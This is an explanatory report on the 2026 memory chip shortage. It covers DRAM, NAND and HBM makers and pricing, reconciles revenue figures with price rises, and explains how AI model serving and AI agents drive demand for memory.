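# The memory chip price surge and shortage of November 2026

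## What memory chips are, who makes them and how they are sold

The memory chip shortage of 2026 is a worldwide shortfall of the chips that hold data in computers, phones and servers. Companies building data centers for artificial intelligence need a great deal of memory, three manufacturers make most of it, and those three cannot raise output quickly. By November 2026 memory cost several times what it had a year before. One common part, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip of the sort that goes into desktop computers, went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026 at the prices large buyers pay, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. (The 369% in that headline is the growth in revenue from one type of memory, DRAM. It is not the rise in its price.)

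The shortage extends beyond AI to makers of phones, laptops, game consoles and cars, which have to compete for the memory chips that data centers don't use. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that data centers will consume 50 to 70 percent of all memory chips produced in 2026.

### The types of memory

TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) forecasts that two technologies, DRAM and NAND flash, will account for 99% of memory chip revenue in 2026.

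DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the working memory of a computer or phone. When someone opens a spreadsheet, the device copies it from storage into DRAM, where the processor reads and changes it. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second (Sean, 2026, *Who Makes DRAM?*). DRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, which is why an unsaved document is lost when the battery dies.

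NAND flash keeps its contents without power. It is much slower than DRAM but costs less per bit. It stores the photos on a phone and the files on a laptop's solid-state drive (SSD). Data centers buy larger, more expensive drives called enterprise SSDs.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of several DRAM chips stacked and wired together vertically. Manufacturers sell these stacks to be placed right beside AI processors, so that data can move between the two very fast. Households never buy HBM, but they use it through chatbots. To answer a question, a chatbot's processors typically read the model's numbers from HBM again for every few letters of the reply.

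All other DRAM is conventional DRAM. Desktop computers and many laptops use DDR (double data rate) memory. Most new machines use the current generation, DDR5, which followed DDR4. The two do not fit the same slot, so the owner of an older PC cannot avoid high DDR4 prices by buying DDR5. Phones, thin laptops and some AI servers use LPDDR, a low-power version that manufacturers usually solder to the circuit board. Most other new servers use DDR5 on modules called RDIMMs, which have an extra chip that steadies the signals so that one machine can hold many modules. The two-processor server board that Sean pictures has 24 modules.

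These products differ much more in how they are used than in how they are made, so a maker can, within limits, move production from one to another. A phone company and a cloud company therefore compete for the same production lines, even though they need different modules.

Sources use "DRAM" in two senses. CSIS mostly uses it for the conventional type, as distinct from HBM. Market researchers count HBM as DRAM, so their revenue estimates cover products from DDR5 through LPDDR5X to HBM, as heise online's *Samsung benefits most from the memory crisis* points out. Figures for "DRAM revenue" and "DRAM market share" nearly always follow the wider usage.

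### Wafers, gigabits and bit shipments

A memory factory starts with wafers, thin discs of silicon about 30 centimeters across. Over some months, machines build hundreds of identical chips on each wafer. Workers and machines then test the chips, cut them apart and package them. A maker can increase output by processing more wafers, which eventually requires more building space and machines, or by moving to a newer manufacturing process that fits more bits on each wafer. Newer NAND processes stack memory cells in layers. SK hynix was expanding production on a 321-layer process in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026).

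The industry prices memory by the gigabit (Gb), roughly a billion bits, while shops sell it by the gigabyte (GB), which is eight gigabits. A 16-gigabyte RAM stick holds 128 gigabits. A manufacturer can build it from eight 16-gigabit chips or from sixteen of the 8-gigabit chips common in DDR4. At the contract prices TechRadar reported, eight 16-gigabit DDR5 chips cost about $70 in October 2025 and $384 in September 2026, excluding assembly, shipping and markup.

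Memory chips come in different capacities, so the number of chips sold is a poor measure of supply. Researchers instead track bit shipments, the total capacity that makers sold in a period. The average selling price is revenue divided by bit shipments.

NAND revenue grew 23% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026), written for the market research firm Counterpoint. Bit shipments rose 6% from the previous quarter and the average selling price rose about 16%, which together give the 23% (1.06 × 1.16 ≈ 1.23). Most of the growth therefore came from the higher average price, but that average also changes when customers switch to different products. SK hynix sold about as many bits of NAND as in the quarter before, yet its average price rose by more than 20%, which Choi attributes to a shift in its sales toward expensive enterprise SSDs.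 Part of that increase came from higher prices for the same drives and part from selling a larger share of expensive ones, and the average alone is not enough to separate the two.

### The makers

Very few companies make DRAM. The table gives Counterpoint's estimates of each maker's share of worldwide DRAM revenue.

| Maker | Home | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | 33% | 38% | 38% |
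| SK hynix | South Korea | 33% | 25% | 29% |
| Micron Technology | United States | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT | China | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| Nanya and others | Taiwan and elsewhere | 2% | 3% | about 3% |

The two earlier columns come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and the last comes from Sean, who quotes Counterpoint's third-quarter estimates. According to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), TrendForce's separate estimates for that quarter were almost the same, with Samsung at 37.8%, SK hynix at 28.7% and Micron at 20.6%.

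The big three took 88% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research put their share at 94% in the second quarter of 2025, and most of what they have lost since then went to CXMT. CSIS says they control 95% of global supply, a figure that better fits the 2025 market.

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) sells conventional DRAM but not HBM, which may hold it back for a while. According to the Korean news report *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026), Counterpoint thinks CXMT's share of revenue could slip further as Samsung and SK hynix ship more HBM4, the newest and most expensive generation. That share could fall even if CXMT made as much memory as before, because its rivals' memory would sell for more.

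The HBM market is even more concentrated. SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the figures add to 101 because of rounding). A year earlier SK hynix had 64%. It had focused more on HBM than its rivals had, and conventional DRAM revenue grew faster, which probably explains why its overall DRAM share fell from 39% to 25% over the same twelve months.

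The small Taiwanese makers Nanya, Winbond and PSMC use older manufacturing processes and sell the older kinds of DRAM that the big three are moving away from. This position benefits them in a shortage. Nanya's revenue rose 59.9% in one quarter, to nearly $4.2 billion, according to TrendForce figures reported by Evertiq.

NAND has more makers: Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, along with Kioxia of Japan, SanDisk of the United States and YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies) of China. Samsung led in the third quarter of 2026 with 24% of the bits and 28% of the revenue. SK hynix, whose NAND business includes the drive maker Solidigm, had 21% of the bits and 19% of the revenue. YMTC came third by bits, with 16%, but fifth by revenue, with 13%. Choi attributes the gap to YMTC's lower prices and to a product range aimed mostly at buyers other than server companies. The Pentagon lists both Chinese firms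 among companies it links to China's military, which complicates any American company's plan to buy from them.

### From maker to buyer

A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip made by Samsung will most probably be sold under a contract. A computer manufacturer such as Dell or Lenovo negotiates with Samsung, usually every month or every quarter, over how much memory it will buy and at what price. The agreed price is called the contract price. The two sides keep their terms private, so the published figure is an average that firms such as TrendForce compile by asking buyers and sellers.

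Contract prices lag the market, and the delay can have a large effect on chipmakers' revenue. Micron reportedly signed its supply contracts earlier than its competitors in 2025 and so benefited later from the price rises; its DRAM revenue grew by about 12% in the last quarter of that year, compared with 25% at SK hynix, according to heise online. Nanya's prices rose by more than 60% in the third quarter of 2026 as old contracts ran out, Sean reports.

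The chip might instead go to a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta. Hyperscalers increasingly buy under long-term agreements, which reserve supply for several years and often limit how far the price can move. SK hynix has said that such agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* says they make large buyers less dependent on the spot market. But those buyers still use the ordinary contract market. North American cloud companies signed multi-year agreements and then placed additional orders for RDIMMs, which TrendForce names as the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026.

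On the spot market, traders, distributors and smaller manufacturers buy chips for immediate delivery at that day's price. Only a small part of the world's memory is sold this way. Spot prices still get a lot of attention because they move daily and tend to reflect changes in demand before contract prices do. They also swing further than contract prices, so they are a poor guide to what Dell or Amazon pays.

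Chips are also sold to module makers such as Team Group and Transcend, which have no memory factories of their own. They buy chips by contract or on the spot market, solder them onto small circuit boards, test the finished modules and sell them under their own brands as RAM sticks or drives. Someone upgrading a home computer often buys through this chain, which runs from a chipmaker such as Samsung to a module maker, perhaps a distributor, and then a shop. Each company holds stock for a time. A module maker with a large stock does well when prices rise and badly when they fall, because it has already paid for the chips.

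Customers cannot always switch to another supplier when their own runs short. Carmakers have to test and approve each model of memory chip before using it in a vehicle, and CSIS notes that the time this takes ties them to their existing suppliers. Samsung's phone business should in principle find it easier to get memory, because another Samsung division makes it.

### Boom and bust before 2025

Past memory shortages have tended to end in gluts. When demand exceeds supply, prices rise steeply, because phones and servers do not work without memory and makers cannot produce much more of it at short notice. Makers spend the resulting profits on new factories, which cost about $20 billion each according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026*. A factory takes years to build, and because competitors respond to the same high prices, they tend to finish their factories at about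 the same time, often after demand has weakened.

Most of the money for a memory chip factory is already spent on the day it opens, whether or not it ever runs full. As long as a chip sells for more than the cost of the materials, power and labor that go into it, the owner loses less by running the factory than by shutting it. So makers keep output high while prices fall, sometimes until the whole industry loses money. Then they cut production and delay new factories, and stocks run down. When demand recovers, there is too little capacity to meet it.

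One such boom peaked in 2018, when cloud companies were expanding their data centers. DRAM in server modules reached about $1 per gigabit, according to the Counterpoint price tracker that TechRadar cites, and prices fell sharply the year after. Purchases of computers and phones then surged during the pandemic, but the surge faded in 2022 and left makers and their customers with large stocks of unsold memory. DRAM makers as a group made an operating loss in 2023, which ICT Business' *Samsung Reclaims Top Memory Spot in 4Q25* attributes to those stocks and to collapsing prices.

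The NAND market was also weak. In the third quarter of 2023, all the major suppliers were holding back production, and the industry's revenue was $9.2 billion, according to TrendForce figures in Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Leads NAND Market in Q3*. NAND revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $46 billion, more than in all of 2023, according to Wccftech's *NAND Revenue Explodes 3.5x to a Record $46 Billion*.

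Most of the companies that would have to build the factories to end the present shortage went through that slump. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) already points to the risk of future overcapacity. TechInsights thinks the swings may be milder this time because long-term agreements commit buyers for years ahead, and it expects profit margins to settle above the averages of earlier cycles.

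## How much prices rose and what each figure measures

The most often quoted figure about the memory boom, 369%, is the growth in DRAM makers' revenue, including HBM. Counterpoint reported in early November 2026 that third-quarter revenue was just under $200 billion, up from a little over $40 billion a year earlier. TechRadar used the figure in a headline about the price of memory, though the article itself correctly describes it as revenue. Le Monde Informatique's headline, *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026), correctly uses *chiffre d'affaires*, the French term for revenue.

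The figure in the TechRadar headline measures revenue, though the headline alone could be read to mean that a $100 stick of RAM now costs $469. Some sticks have risen in price by a similar proportion, but the revenue figure alone does not show this.

### From revenue to price

A rise of 369% means that revenue was 4.69 times the year-earlier figure (the original 100% plus 369%). Dividing by the growth in bit shipments gives the change in the average selling price:

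price now ÷ price a year ago = 4.69 ÷ (bits now ÷ bits a year ago)

If makers shipped the same number of bits in both quarters, the average price was also 4.69 times as high. If they shipped more, the average price rose by less.

Reports of Counterpoint's findings put bit growth at about 4%, but some are vague about the period. TechRadar's summary places the figure right after the annual revenue figure, which makes it look annual too, but the body of the article uses the phrase "in the quarter". ifeng's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) gives no period for comparison. Eastmoney's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元 同比大增369%* (2026) uses the Chinese term for a change from the previous quarter. The quarterly reading is very probably right, so the 4% cannot be used to turn annual revenue growth into annual price growth. For comparison, Choi reports that NAND bits grew 6% on the quarter but 14% on the year.

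None of these accounts gives the growth in DRAM bits over the full year, so the table uses several possible values. The last column is Counterpoint's average for the third quarter of 2026, $1.90 per gigabit, divided by the price multiple.

| Growth in bits over the year | Average price, as a multiple of a year earlier | Rise in price | Implied average in Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.69 | 369% | $0.41 per Gb |
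| 4% | 4.51 | 351% | $0.42 per Gb |
| 10% | 4.26 | 326% | $0.45 per Gb |
| 20% | 3.91 | 291% | $0.49 per Gb |

DRAM as a whole cost roughly four to four and a half times as much as a year earlier. If bits grew 10%, the headline figure overstated the price increase by about 40 percentage points. The error would have been much larger if makers had expanded output quickly.

The revenue figure looks solid because TrendForce's own estimates give nearly the same result. *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025* (TelecomLead) gives TrendForce's total for the third quarter of 2025 as $41.4 billion. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) gives its total for the third quarter of 2026 as $192.6 billion, a rise of 365%.

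In an October 28 note on SK hynix's results, quoted by TechRadar, Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, said that DRAM had once cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit and had climbed to about $2. An increase from that range to the $1.90 average would put prices at 6.3 to 9.5 times their earlier level, which is far too high to match the table. If the average had been 30 cents in the third quarter of 2025, makers would have had to ship about a quarter fewer bits a year later for revenue to rise to only 4.69 times its earlier level. If it had been 20 cents, they would have had to ship about half as many bits, and nobody has reported a drop of either size.

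Hwang's "once" must therefore refer to an earlier time, or to conventional DRAM alone, since HBM costs more per gigabit and raises the average. An earlier time is quite likely. The boom was already under way in the third quarter of 2025, when TrendForce estimates that DRAM revenue grew 30.9% from the previous quarter, so any comparison with that quarter leaves out the first part of the rise.

### Conventional DRAM rose more than the average

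Counterpoint also split the revenue growth by product, ifeng reports. DDR revenue rose 500% over the year, to six times its earlier level. LPDDR revenue rose nearly 400%, and HBM revenue nearly doubled. HBM's share of DRAM revenue shrank during an AI boom because DDR and LPDDR revenue grew so much faster.

As a rough estimate, suppose HBM made up a quarter of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025. If its revenue then doubled while the total grew 4.69 times, its share would have fallen to just under 11% a year later. Revenue from other DRAM would have had to grow about 5.6 times, which lies between the figures for LPDDR and DDR, so the assumed starting share is consistent with Counterpoint's data. If suppliers sold 10% more bits of conventional DRAM, its price per bit would have been about 5.1 times that of a year before.

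### Chips, kits and dollars per gigabit

Buyers pay the price of a specific product, not the average price. A PC maker pays a contract price for a particular chip, while someone building a computer at home pays a shop's price for a kit, usually two matching RAM sticks. The next table compares these prices by dividing each one by the product's capacity in gigabits. The 16-gigabit DDR5 chip at $48, for example, costs $3.00 per gigabit.

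| Product | Earlier price | Later price | Per Gb, earlier | Per Gb, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All DRAM, average selling price | Q3 2025, implied | Q3 2026 | $0.41–0.49 | $1.90 |
| 16Gb DDR5 chip, contract | $8.70 (October 2025) | $48 (September 2026) | $0.54 | $3.00 |
| 8Gb DDR4 chip, contract | $26 (September 2026) | $27.50 (October 2026) | $3.25 | $3.44 |
| 64GB DDR5 kit, retail | $240 (September 2025) | $1,300–1,400 (September 2026) | $0.47 | $2.54–2.73 |

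The price of the DDR5 chip rose to about 5.5 times its starting level in eleven months, an increase of about 450%. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) is the source for the DDR4 prices, which originally come from DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking service. They cover only one month, so the table includes them to show the price level. In September a gigabit of DDR4 cost 25 cents more than a gigabit of the newer DDR5, probably because the largest makers have been dropping DDR4 faster than its users can replace their machines.

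Both chips cost far more per gigabit than the $1.90 average. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the average covers July to September and $48 is the price at the end of that period. Long-term agreements probably account for more of it. 박 reports a TrendForce estimate that such agreements cap the price of about half of all DRAM purchased. A published price for a single PC chip is closer to what a buyer without a price cap pays.

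When Microsoft's Xbox division raised console prices from August 2026, it said the cost of console storage and memory had gone up "by more than 2.5x". That is well below the rise in the DDR5 chip's price, but Microsoft did not give the starting date for its comparison, and its figure combines DRAM with flash.

*Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026), an article for the hardware site Gamers Nexus, contains the Xbox statement and the most detailed retail prices. It averages prices from samples of product listings and compares September 2026 with a year earlier. The average price of 32-gigabyte kits rose 363% for DDR5, which is close to 369% only by coincidence, and 294% for DDR4. The article says the 64-gigabyte DDR5 kits in the table rose around 483%, which is correct for the top of their price range; the bottom of the range gives 442%.

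The retail kits sold for less than the chips inside them would have cost at contract prices. A 64-gigabyte kit holds 512 gigabits, or 32 of the 16-gigabit chips, which would have cost $1,536 at September's contract price. The most likely explanation is that module makers and shops were still selling memory they had bought when it cost less. The same thing seems to have happened a year earlier, when a kit sold for $240 in September and its chips would have cost $278 at October's contract price. If sellers were still working through old stock, retail prices had further to rise in late 2026 even if chip prices did not rise again, unless weak demand forced sellers to accept less.

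Burke and colleagues paid $1,060 in 2024 for 128 gigabytes of DDR5 RDIMMs, which are memory modules for servers and workstations. In September 2026 they found a third-party seller asking $6,800 for similar memory, a rise from $1.04 to $6.64 per gigabit. The later figure is one reseller's asking price, so it gives little indication of what Dell or Amazon pays for such modules.

The Wall Street Journal has reported a nearly tenfold increase for some memory chips, far more than any of the one-year comparisons above. The DDR5 chip would have had to start at $4.80 to rise tenfold by September, but it already cost $8.70 in October 2025. A tenfold rise is easier to reach from an earlier start. For example, $2 is exactly ten times Hwang's lower figure of 20 cents. The Journal's figure may start from the low prices before the boom, or it may describe a type of chip that rose more than the common ones.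 It cannot be compared with the annual figures unless the chip and the starting month are known.

### The path from September 2025 to November 2026

Most of the price increase came between October 2025 and June 2026. The table combines estimates from Counterpoint and TrendForce. The revenue figure for the first quarter of 2026 is Counterpoint's, and the rest are TrendForce's or calculated from its growth rates. The contract prices are all TrendForce's and cover conventional DRAM only.

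| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change on previous quarter | Change in contract prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | +30.9% | |
| Q4 2025 | about $54 billion | +29.4% | +45–50% (forecast) |
| Q1 2026 | about $97 billion | +80% | +90–95% (forecast) |
| Q2 2026 | about $155 billion | about +60% | |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | +24.5% | +13–18% (estimate) |
| Q4 2026 | | | +10–15% (forecast) |

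By November 2025 DRAM makers had almost no stock left. TrendForce wrote that month that cloud companies were willing to pay more, and that other buyers had to raise their own offers to get any supply. It expected contract prices to rise by 45 to 50% in the fourth quarter, but makers' revenue then grew by only 29.4%. Samsung's average selling price rose the most among the big three, but only by about 40%, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. The forecast may have been too high. Makers also likely sold much of the memory they shipped that quarter at prices agreed earlier, as Micron did.

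The largest jump followed in the first quarter of 2026 and was bigger than forecasters had expected. In *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*, a commentary on Micron's results for September to November, Counterpoint Research expected memory prices to rise by "an additional 20% or more" in the first quarter. Counterpoint later put the increase at 80 to 90% for DRAM, NAND and HBM alike, GamesBeat reported. TrendForce first forecast a rise of 55 to 60% for conventional DRAM, then raised its forecast to between 90 and 95%, Rojas notes.

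DRAM revenue grew by 80% in the first quarter of 2026, to nearly $100 billion, according to TelecomLive's *Global DRAM revenue surges 80% sequentially in 1Q26, nears $100 bn milestone*. TrendForce forecast that contract prices including HBM would rise by 80 to 85%. If that forecast was about right, higher prices account for all of the growth, and makers shipped no more memory than in the previous quarter.

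Revenue rose by roughly another 60% in the second quarter. If bit shipments grew a little, the average price rose by around half. Combining that increase with TrendForce's ranges for the other three quarters puts the price in the third quarter of 2026 at 4.7 to 5.2 times its level a year earlier. Two of those ranges are forecasts and the second-quarter price increase is a guess, but the result is close to the 5.1 times estimated from product revenues and not far from the 5.5 times for the DDR5 chip.

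Prices then kept rising, but more slowly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives TrendForce's estimates of the third-quarter increase, which were 13 to 18% for conventional DRAM and 8 to 13% with HBM included. Other evidence suggests a larger increase. Barclays data in TechRadar's article show contract prices up 24% for DDR4 and 20% for DDR5 over three months. And if revenue grew 24.5% while the number of bits sold grew 4%, the average selling price must have risen about 20%. TrendForce made its estimate around the end of the quarter, before the makers had reported their results, and a shift toward more expensive products would also have raised the average selling price.

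The increase also varied widely between companies. SK hynix's DRAM revenue grew 43.4% in the third quarter, to $55.3 billion, while Samsung's grew 19.4% and Micron's 10.4%. 박 reports that SK hynix's average selling price rose the most of the three because it charged North American cloud companies much more than before.

TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise a further 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter. It repeated that range on November 18 and expected smaller increases in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). In 박's account, TrendForce expected the slowdown because long-term agreements set price ceilings and PC and phone makers could hardly absorb another increase. PC DRAM prices were still forecast to rise faster than those of conventional DRAM as a whole. 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18%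 in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026) cites TrendForce for the 13 to 18% range and also reports a forecast that notebook shipments would fall 9% in the quarter, after falling 14% in the previous one.

These percentages are smaller than those of early 2026, but they apply to a much higher price, so a PC maker could still face a larger increase in dollars than in autumn 2025. A 10 to 15% increase on a $48 chip is $4.80 to $7.20. The chip cost $8.70 in October 2025, and the 45 to 50% rise that TrendForce forecast for that quarter would have added about $4.

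The monthly figures for November show the same slowdown. Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) reports that the contract price of standard PC DRAM rose again, to another record, but by less than before because PC demand was weak. (The price of the basic NAND used in memory cards and USB sticks fell, for the first time in 23 months.)

In mid-November, sellers on the spot market were already cutting prices to clear their stocks while buyers waited for further falls, and DDR4 was the weakest, according to 서 (2026) in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*. Daily movements were small. On November 17, the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was flat and the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell 0.24%, according to TrendForce data in Eastmoney's *机构：DDR5 16Gb (2Gx8) 4800/5600现货均价较上日持平* (2026).

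Reports differ on how long prices have been rising. Rojas counts October as the nineteenth consecutive monthly gain for the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, while Edaily counts November as the eighth for PC DRAM. A month of flat prices would end one streak but might not end the other. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei, as cited in Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), counts ten consecutive months of record prices, with DRAM at more than double its price at the end of 2025. That increase looks smaller than the others partly because it is measured from after the jump in late 2025. Some buyers, including Chinese companies, had begun to delay purchases because memory had become too expensive.

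## Why AI data centers need so much memory

North American cloud companies kept buying memory even at these prices. A large AI model can answer questions at a useful speed only if all of it is in fast memory, and every conversation in progress needs additional memory.

### Where the memory goes when a model answers

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. Before anyone can use the model, its operator copies the weights from SSDs into the HBM of one or more GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI).

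When a request arrives, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The GPUs run these tokens through the model's layers, and in each layer they compute two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. The model uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter for the next one, and the values hold what those tokens contribute. The GPUs keep both lists in memory, in the key-value cache. Without this cache, they would have to process the whole conversation again to generate each new token.

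The GPUs then write the reply one token at a time. For each token, they read the weights and the conversation's entire cache, then add the new token's keys and values to the cache.

The table uses the example of a model with 70 billion weights and a conversation of 128,000 tokens, or roughly 95,000 English words. The model's other dimensions are those of Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta published in 2024. Leading commercial models are probably much larger, but their makers keep the details secret.

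| Use | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB |
| Cache for one token | 2 lists × 80 layers × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes | 0.33 MB |
| Cache for the whole conversation | 128,000 tokens × 0.33 MB | 42 GB |
| Results each GPU shares per new token | 160 exchanges × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes | 2.6 MB |

The last row applies when several GPUs run one model together. Each GPU does part of the work in every layer, and they have to combine their results twice per layer before they can go on. These exchanges take up very little memory, but the GPUs wait while they happen, so the links between GPUs have to be fast. Much more data moves if one group of GPUs reads the requests and another writes the replies, because the first group has to send the second the full 42-gigabyte cache.

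Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 GPU has roughly 192 gigabytes of HBM and can read about 8 terabytes a second from it. The weights and one full-length conversation take up 182 gigabytes, so they just fit. Reading all of that for each token takes about 23 milliseconds, which limits the GPU to about 44 tokens a second. The DDR5 attached to a server's main processor delivers about 0.6 terabytes a second, which would allow only about three tokens a second.

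Over the past two decades, computing speed has tripled every two years, while the speed at which DRAM delivers data has grown by a factor of only 1.6 every two years, according to *Total Recall*, a report on AI and memory by the investment bank William Blair. Expensive GPUs sit idle when data arrive too slowly.

Operators serve many users at once because a single reading of the weights can produce a token for each user. The users share the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. Eight such GPUs have 1,536 gigabytes of HBM. After the weights are loaded, this leaves room for 33 conversations of 128,000 tokens or more than 2,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens. The memory an operator needs therefore depends as much on the length of conversations as on the number of users.

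A 42-gigabyte cache fills about $640 worth of DRAM at the average price for the third quarter of 2026. In TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, Counterpoint's MS Hwang says HBM4 is heading toward $4 per gigabit. At that price, the same amount of HBM4 would cost about $1,340. The operator can reuse the memory for another user once the conversation ends.

Engineers can reduce all these figures. Storing each weight in one byte rather than two cuts the first row of the table in half, and many newer models compress the cache. Some models also use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, which saves reading time, though the GPUs still have to hold all of them. But conversations have grown longer. TechInsights' *System Memory is No Longer an Afterthought in AI Server Design* (2026) describes models that can take in millions of tokens at once and systems that handle thousands of sessions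 at a time. At a million tokens, the cache in the example would take up 328 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the weights.

If a user leaves a conversation for ten minutes, the operator can delete the cache and recompute it when the user returns, or move it from HBM to the server's DDR5 or an SSD. TrendForce expects SSDs to take over more of this kind of work, because HBM costs too much to use everywhere and hard disks are too slow. A single conversation can therefore use HBM, conventional DRAM and NAND at different times.

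Training a model takes more memory per weight than running one. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight because the system also stores the current corrections to the weights and a record of earlier ones. The model in the example would need 1.1 terabytes, plus the memory needed to process the training text.

### Why AI agents need ordinary server memory

An AI agent is a program in which a model uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. An agent that fixes a bug might search through a company's code, change a file, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. The model runs on GPUs, but the search and the tests run on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every server, and CPUs use conventional DRAM. If each agent needs 4 gigabytes for its own copy of the code and the programs that test it, a thousand agents need 4 terabytes. The model's cache also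 grows, because the model has to read the results of each step.

Agents also use CPUs for tasks such as passing data between tools and checking other agents' work (TrendForce, 2026). TrendForce expects systems built for agents to go from one CPU for every four or eight GPUs to about one for every GPU. Counterpoint's figures for cloud AI systems, reported by ifeng, show the ratio of GPUs to CPUs narrowing from 4:1 to 2:1, with a further move toward 1:1. A company with 1,000 GPUs would have 250 CPUs at 4:1, 500 at 2:1 and 1,000 at 1:1.

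Agents may not be the only reason for the change. A common older server design had eight GPUs and two CPUs, a GPU-to-CPU ratio of 4:1. TrendForce notes that Nvidia's NVL72 racks have one CPU for every two GPUs. Cloud companies that replaced the older servers with these racks would have moved from 4:1 to 2:1 whatever software they ran. The move from 2:1 to 1:1 would be better evidence that agents are driving demand, because companies would have to buy CPUs beyond those in the GPU racks. Nvidia and Arm have introduced racks of CPUs for this purpose.

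The amount of memory attached to each CPU has also grown. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each CPU socket has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation, Blackwell, according to Counterpoint. A rack with 36 CPUs would therefore hold 54 terabytes of conventional DRAM, in this case LPDDR, which would be enough for 4,500 phones with 12 gigabytes each. The rack's 72 GPUs have 288 gigabytes of HBM4 each, according to Nvidia's specifications, or about 21 terabytes in total, so the rack would contain more than two and a half times as much conventional DRAM as HBM.

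This helps to explain how HBM's share of DRAM revenue could fall while HBM revenue nearly doubled. Brady Wang, an associate director at Counterpoint, says agents are causing "unprecedented demand for conventional DRAM", TechRadar reports. The revenue figures alone are not enough to prove this, because most of the growth in DDR and LPDDR revenue came from higher prices. Those prices could also have risen because makers moved production from conventional DRAM to HBM. TrendForce gives both explanations. Figures for how many bits cloud companies bought for their CPUs would be a better test.

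In late 2025, cloud companies began to expand their general-purpose servers as well as their AI servers, according to TrendForce findings in I-Connect007. They had mainly been buying HBM3E, LPDDR5X and the highest-capacity RDIMMs, but they began ordering RDIMMs in a wide range of capacities. TrendForce attributes the change to growing use of finished AI models, rather than the training of new ones, and says the additional orders sharply raised contract prices for conventional DRAM.

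### How much of the world's memory goes to data centers

Published estimates range from about 20% to 70%, mostly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Date | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, citing Commercial Times | December 2025 | Nearly 20% in 2026 | AI's use of DRAM production capacity |
| Tews | March 2026 | About 70% in 2026 | Data centers' use of all memory chips, no unit given |
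| CSIS | 2026 | 50–70% in 2026 | Data centers' use of all memory chips, no unit given |
| DIGITIMES | December 2026 | Over 60% in 2027 | Servers' share of DRAM demand, no unit given |

The lowest figure, 20%, comes from a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which TrendForce (2025) summarized. It weights each type of memory by the factory capacity needed to make it, so a gigabyte of HBM counts as four gigabytes of standard DRAM, and a gigabyte of GDDR7, a type of graphics memory, counts as 1.7. If HBM accounted for the whole 20%, it would make up about 6% of the gigabytes shipped. The estimate appears to leave out most of the ordinary DRAM in general-purpose servers.

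The 70% figure appears in *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips* (Tews, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Like the range that CSIS cites, it covers all data centers, including those that run email, payroll and online shops. Servers already used more than a third of the world's DRAM in 2023, so neither figure measures how much memory AI uses.

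The most recent estimate, in DIGITIMES's *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026), is that servers will account for just over 60% of DRAM demand in 2027. It also covers servers in general, but it excludes NAND, which the two earlier estimates for 2026 include. If data centers really took 70% of all memory in 2026, 60% of DRAM a year later would look low. The two figures could both be right if one measures revenue and the other measures bits, since HBM costs more per gigabit and so makes up a larger share of revenue than of bits.

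TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND will account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These percentages are shares of the companies' budgets, not of the world's memory purchases, but they can help to check the other estimates.

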